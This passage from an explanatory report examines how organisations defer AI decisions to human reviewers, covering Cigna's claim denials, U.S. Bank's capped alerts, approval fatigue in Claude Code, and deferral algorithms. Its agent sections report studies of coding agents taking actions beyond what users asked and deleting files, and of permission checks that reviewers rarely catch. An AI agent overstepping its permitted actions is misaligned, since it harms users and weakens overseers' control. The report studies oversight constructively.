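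Even with the best message, participants were wrong 38 percent of the time. In the cost example from the first section, where a mistake costs 1 and a review costs 0.1, deferring to a reviewer with that error rate is worthwhile only for scores between about 0.48 and 0.52. Individual volunteers had labelled the wider collection of photographs with about 96 percent accuracy, which would have justified deferring a much wider range of scores. An organisation that measures its reviewers on ordinary items may badly overestimate how well they do on deferred ones.

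People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3 percent of the photographs it got right and 50.5 percent of those it got wrong. A human check therefore removes fewer of the model's mistakes than it would if the errors were unrelated.

An AI system that sometimes abstains may change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while for others the AI abstained on a random subset. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had to spend less effort reconciling the advice with their own views. Other participants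 tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so accepting it was usually wise. If the advice were less reliable, the same increase in acceptance could lead to more mistakes.

Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that banks have started to worry about staff who stop noticing the errors of a model that is usually right.

### Cigna's 1.2-second decisions

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, in which most reviews were completed but involved very little scrutiny. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

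According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken around 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

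Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company said the description was "incorrect" but declined to give details. It later told ProPublica it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators.

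Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that it identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would have required many more doctors. A doctor's careful reading would add little if the list were always right, but it could be wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

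Few such errors would be discovered, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Patients who didn't appeal had a letter signed by a doctor but couldn't tell how long the doctor had spent on it.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Many AI coding agents ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier figure was 93 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

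A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A user who reads them all and rejects 30 has the same approval rate as one who rejects 30 at random.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous requests rejected | 18 of 20 | about 1 of 20 |
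| Harmless requests rejected | 12 | about 29 |

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users look harder at plans than at individual commands. They may also have more reason to object to a plan, since a safe plan can still be the wrong way to build something.

Experiments that plant a dangerous request give better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

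Anthropic published the results while promoting that automated reviewer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. People who get through 50 requests may click quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop. But the detection rate was 13.6 percent, so developers could be several times more careful with their own files and still miss many dangerous commands.

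Developers describe themselves as more attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, though about a third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly all were more comfortable letting an agent read files than change them, and 69.2 percent said they were less likely to let it delete any. Approving routine requests quickly and pausing at deletions is a sensible use of limited attention, provided that the danger is visible.

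User review is often inadequate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading the request carefully doesn't help much if the user can't see what the script will do.

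Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first wrote rules that set each type of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

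The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 percent for the group that judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, as we would expect from the rare-target effect. More than a third of the requests in Yan's experiment were bad, while each of Anthropic's sessions had a single planted command, though the tasks and people also differed.

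Experienced users may also shift their attention from approving individual actions to interrupting the agent when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a mistake that develops over several steps, but it comes too late if a command has already deleted something.

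### Test items, second readers and other remedies

If people miss rare targets because they have stopped expecting them, adding some known ones should help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary searches. In one condition, the researchers also mixed in 50 test searches that all contained a T, and told participants afterwards where it was. In that condition, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with no significant rise in false alarms.

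The improvement didn't carry over well to other targets. When participants had to find either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test searches. A platform that planted old examples of violent threats in its queue might therefore make moderators better at spotting threats without helping them notice a new kind of fraud.

Test items also take review time. Becker and colleagues added one for every five ordinary searches, so a sixth of all searches were tests. At that ratio, the platform with 20,000 deferred posts and time for 18,000 reviews a day could review only 15,000 real posts, and its completion rate would fall from 90 to 75 percent. It would have to raise its detection rate by a fifth, for instance from 60 to 72 percent, to catch as much harm as before. A team with spare time could add the tests without losing real reviews.

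Several simpler remedies have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the rare-target effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they had missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches, and only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection. False alarms also rose in that experiment.

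Having two people check each item has produced mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases were no better than double screening at detecting cancers, so a second reader may be the simpler choice where there are enough staff. In an overloaded queue, however, adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of harmful posts caught. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of harmful posts and their errors are independent, two reviewers together catch 84 percent. But the platform with time for 18,000 reviews could then cover only 9,000 of its 20,000 deferred posts, so it would catch about 38 percent of the harmful posts in the queue, compared with 54 percent with one reviewer per post.

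## Why does the share of deferred items change over time?

An organisation that hires enough reviewers for today's queue may have too few in six months, even if it receives the same number of items, because the deferral rate can change. There are four main causes:

- The incoming items change, so the model is uncertain about more or fewer of them.
- A model update changes the confidence scores.
- Managers move the thresholds, as Waymo in effect did when it made its cars ask less often during blackouts.
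- Users widen what the system may do without asking them.

### Fixed thresholds and shifting scores

Suppose a platform installs a new classifier that scores every post 0.05 higher than the old one did, but keeps its thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9.

| Old score | Posts per day | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 948,000 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 21,000 | Accept | Defer |
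| 0.10 to 0.85 | 19,000 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,000 | Defer | Reject |
| Above 0.90 | 11,000 | Reject | Reject |

Deferrals double from 20,000 to 40,000 a day, or from 2 to 4 percent of posts. If reviewers can handle 18,000 a day, the completion rate falls from 90 to 45 percent. The posts are the same and the new classifier ranks them in the same order as the old one, so a test of how well it separates harmful posts from harmless ones would give the same result.

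Raising both thresholds by 0.05 would restore the old queue, but that is only right if the old scores were accurate. If the old classifier underestimated the risk, a post it scored at 0.07 had a 12 percent chance of being harmful and already needed review.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) saw a similar shift in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested a Google AI system as a possible second reader in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. If the AI would recall a woman for more tests and the first reader wouldn't, the case would go to a panel, so a higher AI recall rate would mean more work for people.

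On archived images, the AI recalled 6.3 percent of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9 percent of those screened on a newer one. The researchers then ran the system at two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They started with thresholds chosen using images from 2016, but raised them after about two weeks because the AI was recalling too many women.

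| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked cases about as well as before, so changing the thresholds was a reasonable remedy. The AI met its target of staying within two percentage points of the first reader at service 1, but missed it at service 2. Newer machines were probably only part of the cause, since the human readers had become more selective and the mix of cases had changed too. The researchers also had to use the recall rate in place of accuracy, because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. A recall rate can show that a panel will have too much work, but not how many cancers a stricter threshold would miss.

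In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine reduced the number of mammograms that the AI flagged by nearly a third. The AI would still have sent at least twice as many cases to group discussion as the existing screening programme did.

The deferral rate can stay steady while the kinds of cases that reach reviewers change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a commercial model on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The share with the highest risk score rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. Of 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, 90 had the highest score under the old version and 89 under the new one, but 24 of the original 90 had left the top group and 23 others had entered it. The share of all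 mammograms with the lowest score fell from 12.2 to 9.0 percent, so a clinic that let the AI clear only those cases would have had almost 3,800 more to read under the new version.

Organisations that use another company's model may not control when it changes. In its *Moderation* guide for developers, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. Recalibration requires scores that still distinguish between items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which examines AI models that grade other models' work, describes a case in which 93 percent of the scores were identical. With scores like those, a tiny change in a threshold could send nearly all items to review or almost none.

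The deferral rate can change even in a system with no threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes deferral, which the application imposes after the model answers, from abstention that a model learns in training, where "I don't know" is one of its possible answers. Retraining can make the model give that answer more or less often, and the application's settings won't show why.

Researchers have proposed ways to adjust thresholds automatically. The method in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) uses recent data to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level, then sets the threshold at the lowest level that meets an accuracy target. This protects accuracy but doesn't limit the share of items deferred. The method also needs correct answers for recent items, and a platform may have those only for items that people reviewed.

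*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a more cautious system that applies a stricter threshold to all inputs once it detects a general change in them, so detecting a change can only increase deferrals. On a platform, a breaking news story could then send many unrelated posts to review on the day reviewers have the least time.

### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

Managers can also set the number of deferrals in advance. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, did this with software that generated alerts about unusual transactions that could be money laundering. Investigators decided which of these transactions to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The main accounts are the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

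One of the bank's tools scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of one for every transaction above a certain level of risk. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. A second tool applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that typically produced the most.

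In internal memos, the bank usually justified the cuts to the first tool by saying that the rules were more likely to find suspicious activity. That could justify limiting the first tool, but it doesn't explain why the bank capped the rules too. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in its documents that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period, it had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts for over 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

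A cap hides a shortage of reviewers because it removes items before they enter a queue. Suppose 2,000 transactions a month are risky enough to need a review, but investigators have time for only 500.

| Each month | No cap | Cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Alerts reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Completion rate | 25% | 100% |
| Growth in backlog | 1,500 | 0 |
| Risky transactions nobody reviews | 1,500 | 1,500 |

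When the system caps alerts at 500, the risky transactions it excludes look the same in the records as ordinary ones. If the number of risky transactions doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, the system still produces 500 alerts, but the score needed to trigger one rises. The completion rate stays at 100 percent, while the number of risky transactions that nobody reviews rises from 1,500 to 3,500. Without a cap, the extra alerts would create a visible backlog within a month.

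U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing to find what its caps excluded. From at least 2007, investigators checked samples of transactions just below the cut-offs. An outside consultant did a similar check in about 2014.

| Test | Share that was suspicious |
|---|---|
| 47 items tested by October 2009 | 17 items, or 36% |
| Tests of four rules in the year to November 2011 | 30% to 80%, with an average of 50% |
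| Consultant's sample of 68 accounts from 2013 | 26 accounts, or 38% |

The first two rows count items that led to a report, while the consultant counted accounts with activity that had no reasonable explanation. The bank's memo gave the 2009 result as 26 percent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 percent. If the 47 items were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 24 and 50 percent. That range was narrow enough to show the cut-off was too high.

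The officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work sent these results to the chief compliance officer in December 2009. The memo described staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. After getting no reply, the officer sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

The bank stopped the tests around April 2012. The employee who wrote the minutes said this was because most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but the analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half had crossed it. According to the US Department of Justice, the tests were stopped mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the resources to address.

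A new anti-money-laundering officer, who joined in July 2012, ordered an end to the cap on the first tool. In February 2013 the bank replaced the cap with fixed score thresholds. These looked as if they measured risk, but the bank had chosen them to produce about 500 alerts a month, which reproduced the old cap. The caps on the rules remained until 2014, when an examiner from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found evidence of the practice. Bank officials had concealed it for years, and the chief compliance officer had removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

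The bank later re-examined transactions from several six-month periods under an agreement with the OCC. This lookback produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports, covering over $318 million, to suppressed alerts. The others involved high-risk customers, cash services and money transfers that the bank had failed to monitor.

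About 9 percent of the new alerts led to a report, compared with an average of 50 percent in the bank's 2011 tests. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the lookback included other failures. The tests had also sampled transactions right next to the threshold, where suspicious activity was probably most common. The tests were good evidence for lowering the threshold but couldn't show how much suspicious activity lay further below it.

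In February 2018 the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a settlement with prosecutors. The settlement also covered late reports about a payday lender convicted of money laundering. The OCC imposed a $75 million penalty. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million as a separate payment, counting money from the criminal settlement toward the rest. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. By the time of the settlement, the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

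### Human review in Amazon's shops

The deferral rate can also stay high when a company expects it to fall. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so they can leave without going through a checkout. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites figures from the news site The Information that the system required about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. The target was 20 to 50.

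Amazon (2024) called it "erroneous" to report that the system relies on people watching from afar, and said that staff label data to improve the software and don't watch live video to produce receipts. A spokesperson said that employees checked only "a small minority" of shopping visits. The Information reported in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that Amazon accepted that its staff in India validated some transactions but disputed how many people worked there. The Information also said that other media had distorted the original story.

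Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review. Labelling an old video to train the model isn't a deferral, because no receipt depends on it. One difficult purchase might also need several reviews. The number of receipts that waited for a person would help settle the question, but the published figures don't include it.

The size of a purchase may matter too. If the software is uncertain about 2 percent of items, independently of each other, it has a 6 percent chance of needing help with a three-item purchase and a 55 percent chance with a 40-item one. Amazon now favours the system for small shops and offers a smart shopping cart in large ones. Amazon says this is because people buying a lot of groceries like to see a running total.

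### AI agents that ask less often

The share of an AI agent's actions deferred for a person's approval depends heavily on the product's settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several coding agents. Claude Code's default mode at the time required approval for every action, while OpenAI's Codex required it only for actions outside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that six of the 30 agents it examined could carry out tasks without any human involvement once a company had deployed them.

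Users then change these settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions from February 2026. New users of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

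Growing trust may explain the change. Users may also have been setting up the product the way they had always wanted it, since manual approval was the default. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility in a text that The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Better models are probably not the whole explanation, because the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, instead of jumping with each new model.

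Users can lower the deferral rate with one click by granting a lasting permission. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve either a single action or a broader permission for a session or longer. Suppose an agent asks before each of 100 actions, 60 of which run Python code. If the user approves all Python commands at the start, the agent asks only 40 times, even though the model hasn't improved. Python code can also delete files or send data, so the user may have allowed much more than they intended.

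By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a permission rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Frequent permission requests may be part of the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users with approval fatigue, who allowed everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

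Experts also delegate more work with each instruction. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that each prompt led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the people doing it. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up a five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions, or about 40 percent more from bottom to top.

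In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans so that an automated reviewer checks actions that would previously have gone to the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The change reduced the number of approval requests to users, independently of their experience or the agent's confidence.

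Agents can also choose to stop and ask questions. In the February analysis, Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11 percent of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches. Counting every question as a deferral would therefore overstate how many risky actions reach a person. The Decoder reports that among developers who used Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 87 percent of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

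### Meta's shift towards user reports

The deferral rate doesn't count items that never enter the sorting process. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* quotes a 2025 statement by Meta that it was "relying more on reports from users instead of proactive detection" for many types of violation, including hateful conduct. In proactive detection, software looks for violations without waiting for a complaint.

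Meta said it wanted to reduce enforcement mistakes. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) also describes expanding cross-check to more users to prevent mistaken penalties. Fewer false alarms would protect harmless posts and leave reviewers more time for the rest, but harmful posts that nobody reports may never be checked.

Suppose 1,000 hateful posts appear in a day. Software would flag 600 of them and users would report 300, with 200 posts in both groups, so the two methods together would find 700. If the platform relied on user reports alone, the review queue would shrink and its completion rate might improve, but the 400 posts that only the software flags would stay up unchecked. The real loss would be smaller, because Meta has reduced proactive detection but not abandoned it. The loss would also vary between communities. For example, members of a group that shares hateful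 posts may not want to report them.

User reports can fail too. In the Board's case, a user reported the picture of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, but Meta left it up until the Board asked about it.

Outsiders can't tell how much hateful content the change leaves undetected. The Board had asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people could compare across languages or regions, and to track how much content attacks particular groups. Meta said it would share figures from a new measurement system as the system matured, but had not yet given the Board any. It declined to track attacks on particular groups because of limited resources.

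### A better model or a narrower band

A falling deferral rate is an improvement if the model has learned to decide more cases correctly, but the rate can also fall because the organisation accepts more mistakes. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment, for instance, loosening the error target sharply reduced deferrals even though the network stayed the same.

The error rate on automatic decisions helps to show whether the model has improved or the deferral band has become too narrow. If the model decides more items, its error rate does not rise, and the items are no easier than before, it has improved. If its error rate rises as deferrals fall, the band has probably become too narrow for the old standard of accuracy. To separate these effects from changes in the incoming items, an organisation can keep the old model and run both versions on the same samples. The figures below are invented.

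| Items | Model | Thresholds | Deferral rate | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Old | Old | 2.0% | |
| June | Old | Old | 1.8% | Easier items |
| June | New | Set to match the old model's error rate in June | 1.5% | Better model |
| June | New | Actually in use | 1.0% | Narrower band |

Here the rate halves, but the better model accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.0 percentage points. The narrower band accounts for 0.5.

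The comparison requires people to check a random sample of the decisions the system made by itself. U.S. Bank did part of this with its below-threshold tests, but only close to the cut-off. Appeals can't replace a random sample, because they miss errors that nobody notices or challenges. The sample has to be large when what people are looking for is rare. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations to measure how well an AI detects cancer in one group of women to within five percentage points.

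It also helps to record why each threshold has its current value. *X-LocVul* (2026), which tests software that finds security flaws in code, recommends storing the calibration data, the expected share of real flaws, the acceptable number of false alarms and the date of the last check. For AI agents, the records should also include which actions went ahead because of a standing permission. Otherwise, a drop in approval requests after a user approves all Python commands could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

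Anthropic's evidence for its automated reviewer shows how hard it can be to make a fair comparison. Among coding sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This suggests that asking people less often can reduce harm when another check takes their place. But users had chosen their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Randomly assigning volunteers to the two settings would give a clearer answer.

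## Can a deferral rule take account of how many reviewers there are?

Unlike Chow's fixed thresholds, a deferral rule can adapt to its reviewers if it uses information such as how many cases each can handle, how many cases are waiting, who is on shift and who is getting tired. Researchers have designed rules that do this, but each uses only some of that information, and the tests so far have relied on simulated reviewers or recorded data.

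### Limits on each reviewer's workload

The simplest approach is to fix the number of cases a reviewer can take and choose the ones where a review helps most. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of these three cases:

| Case | Chance the model is right | Chance the reviewer is right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| C | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

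The reviewer is better than the model on all three cases, so ordinary learning to defer would defer all three to the reviewer. A rule that defers the model's least certain case would choose A, but a review helps most in B.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues solve larger versions of this problem in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right on each case, then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's cases, so that mistakes cost as little as possible and no reviewer exceeds their limit. They tested it on fraud alerts from a dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated, fallible analysts. On average, its mistakes cost 8.4 percent less than those of the methods they compared it to.

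That result is better evidence about matching cases to people than about coping with a shortage of people, because the experiment gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts, so people decided roughly 90 percent of them.

DeCCaF takes its workload limits when the system runs, so a manager can lower one when an analyst calls in sick. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) instead builds the division of work into training. AlphaGalileo's press release on the research, *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, presents this as a way to set workload limits without adjusting them afterwards. This approach probably suits a hospital with steady staffing better than one where the number of available radiologists can change from day to day.

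The chance that no reviewer will be free also affects how to train the model. When a classifier and its deferral rule train together, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method, the classifier can perform poorly on cases that the system will probably defer, because its mistakes on them don't count during training. If no reviewer is free, the classifier has to decide those cases. Alves and colleagues train the two parts separately for this reason. The choice matters most where unreviewed items get the model's best guess by default.

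Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, limit each decision-maker's long-run share of the work, for example to 90 percent for a model and 10 percent for a doctor. They prove that the best rule subtracts a penalty for each decision-maker from their expected accuracy on a case, then assigns the case to whoever has the highest result. If the doctor's penalty is 0.2 and the model's is zero, a case that the doctor would get right 95 percent of the time goes to the doctor only if the model's expected accuracy is below 75 percent.

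Their algorithm uses a running count to approximate the penalty for sending a case to the doctor. If the target is to send the doctor 10 percent of cases, the count rises by 0.9 whenever the doctor gets a case and falls by 0.1 whenever the model gets one, though never below zero. Wu and colleagues call this count a "virtual queue", but it measures how far the doctor is over the target, not how many cases are waiting.

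Like the classical theory, all these methods leave out waiting time because they treat each reviewer's answer as immediate. A doctor with a limit of 50 scans a day can stay within it even if all 50 arrive at nine in the morning and the last patient waits until evening.

### Weighing harm against the queue

Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm for content moderation, called BACID, that does count waiting items. Their model divides time into short periods. A post has a lifetime, which is the number of periods during which people view it. The algorithm knows the average harm of each type of post, but only a reviewer can find out how harmful an individual post is. BACID handles each new post as follows:

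1. It leaves the post up if posts of that type are harmless on average, and removes it otherwise.
2. It estimates the expected loss per period if that decision is wrong for this post, and multiplies it by the post's lifetime.
3. It multiplies the result by a small constant and compares it with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If the result is at least as large, the post joins the queue.
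4. When it chooses the next post for review, it favours types with long queues and quick reviews, and takes the oldest post of the chosen type.

The constant in step 3 is 1 ÷ √(number of types × longest lifetime). With two types and a longest lifetime of 200 periods, it is 1 ÷ √400, or 0.05. Suppose the expected loss is 0.4 per period for both types, but people view guides for 200 periods and news clips for 50. A guide scores 0.4 × 200 × 0.05 = 4, so it joins the queue if no more than four guides are waiting. A news clip scores 1, so it joins if no more than one clip is waiting. The queues therefore never hold more than five guides and two clips, however many arrive.

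A post that doesn't join the queue keeps the result of step 1, and a queued post keeps it until someone reviews it. The default outcome is therefore the model's best guess.

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by their regret, which here means the average loss per period beyond that of a benchmark that can plan for changes in arrivals and staffing. In their example, one post arrives every period, and the only reviewer has a 50 percent chance of finishing a review in each period. The benchmark reviews half of the posts without delay. The stakes of a post are the expected loss if the model's decision stands for the post's whole lifetime.

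- A policy that relies on the model alone has a regret of at least half the stakes of a post.
- A policy that sends every post for review has a regret of at least a sixth of the stakes, once it has run for long enough.
- BACID's regret grows no faster than the square root of the lifetime.

If lifetimes quadruple, the minimum regret of the first two policies also quadruples, while the upper limit on BACID's regret only doubles. Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed policy without randomness can improve on this square-root growth in every situation.

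Universal review can turn out even worse than the figure of one sixth. In the example, the queue grows by about one post every two periods and the reviewer takes the oldest post first, so eventually every new post waits longer than its lifetime. The reviewer is then always busy but looks only at posts that nobody views any more, which prevents no more harm than having no reviewer.

Fixed thresholds don't solve the problem either. If every post in a given period scores outside the defer band, the reviewers have nothing to do and the system performs like the model alone.

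Lykouris and Weng also simulated half a million periods with two types of post, one harmless on average and one borderline. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 of every 5,000 periods, and two worked for the other 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for all lifetimes between 50 and 500 periods, while the regret of five other policies generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of the five did poorly even though it adjusted its deferrals to the exact arrival rates and staffing in every period, because it did not take account of how many posts were actually waiting.

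The near-zero figure makes BACID look slightly better than it is, because the benchmark in this simulation had to review each post in the period it arrived, while BACID could hold posts for a quieter time.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

Saketos and colleagues designed a similar rule, called KL-PBD, for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a human expert. Each answer comes with a confidence level. For example, the system can put the same question to the model 20 times and count how many of the answers agree. KL-PBD defers a question when:

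the model's accuracy at that confidence level < 1 − M(n) ÷ c

Here c is the cost of a wrong answer and n is the number of questions already waiting. M(n) is the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the expert's time and the expected cost of the extra delay to this question and later ones. The rule follows from comparing the expected cost of giving the model's answer, (1 − accuracy) × c, with the cost of deferring, M(n).

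In the researchers' main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert has a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in each round. In the last round, when no more questions will arrive, M(n) is 0.25 + 0.03 × ((n + 1) ÷ 0.35 − 1), where the expression multiplied by 0.03 is the new question's expected wait in rounds.

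| Questions already waiting | Expected wait | M(n) | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 rounds | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 19 rounds | 0.82 | 18% |

If the model is right 60 percent of the time at some confidence level, a question at that level goes to the expert when the queue is empty but not when three others are waiting. Without a penalty for waiting, the threshold would be 75 percent whatever the queue's length. In earlier rounds the thresholds can be lower than in the table, because a deferred question may also delay questions that haven't arrived yet.

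The rule uses the model's true accuracy at each confidence level, which the system has to learn from the experts' answers. Saketos and colleagues tested how well it learns this with two small Qwen language models, using mathematics problems from GSM8K and NuminaMath and medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The models' answers were real, but the experts and the queue were simulated. One question arrived in each of 100,000 rounds, and the experts could answer at most about 35 percent of them.

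Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy on the mathematics problems but a poor one on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A version of the rule that treated the confidence score as accurate performed about as well as KL-PBD on mathematics. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD that had the lowest regret in all six tests.

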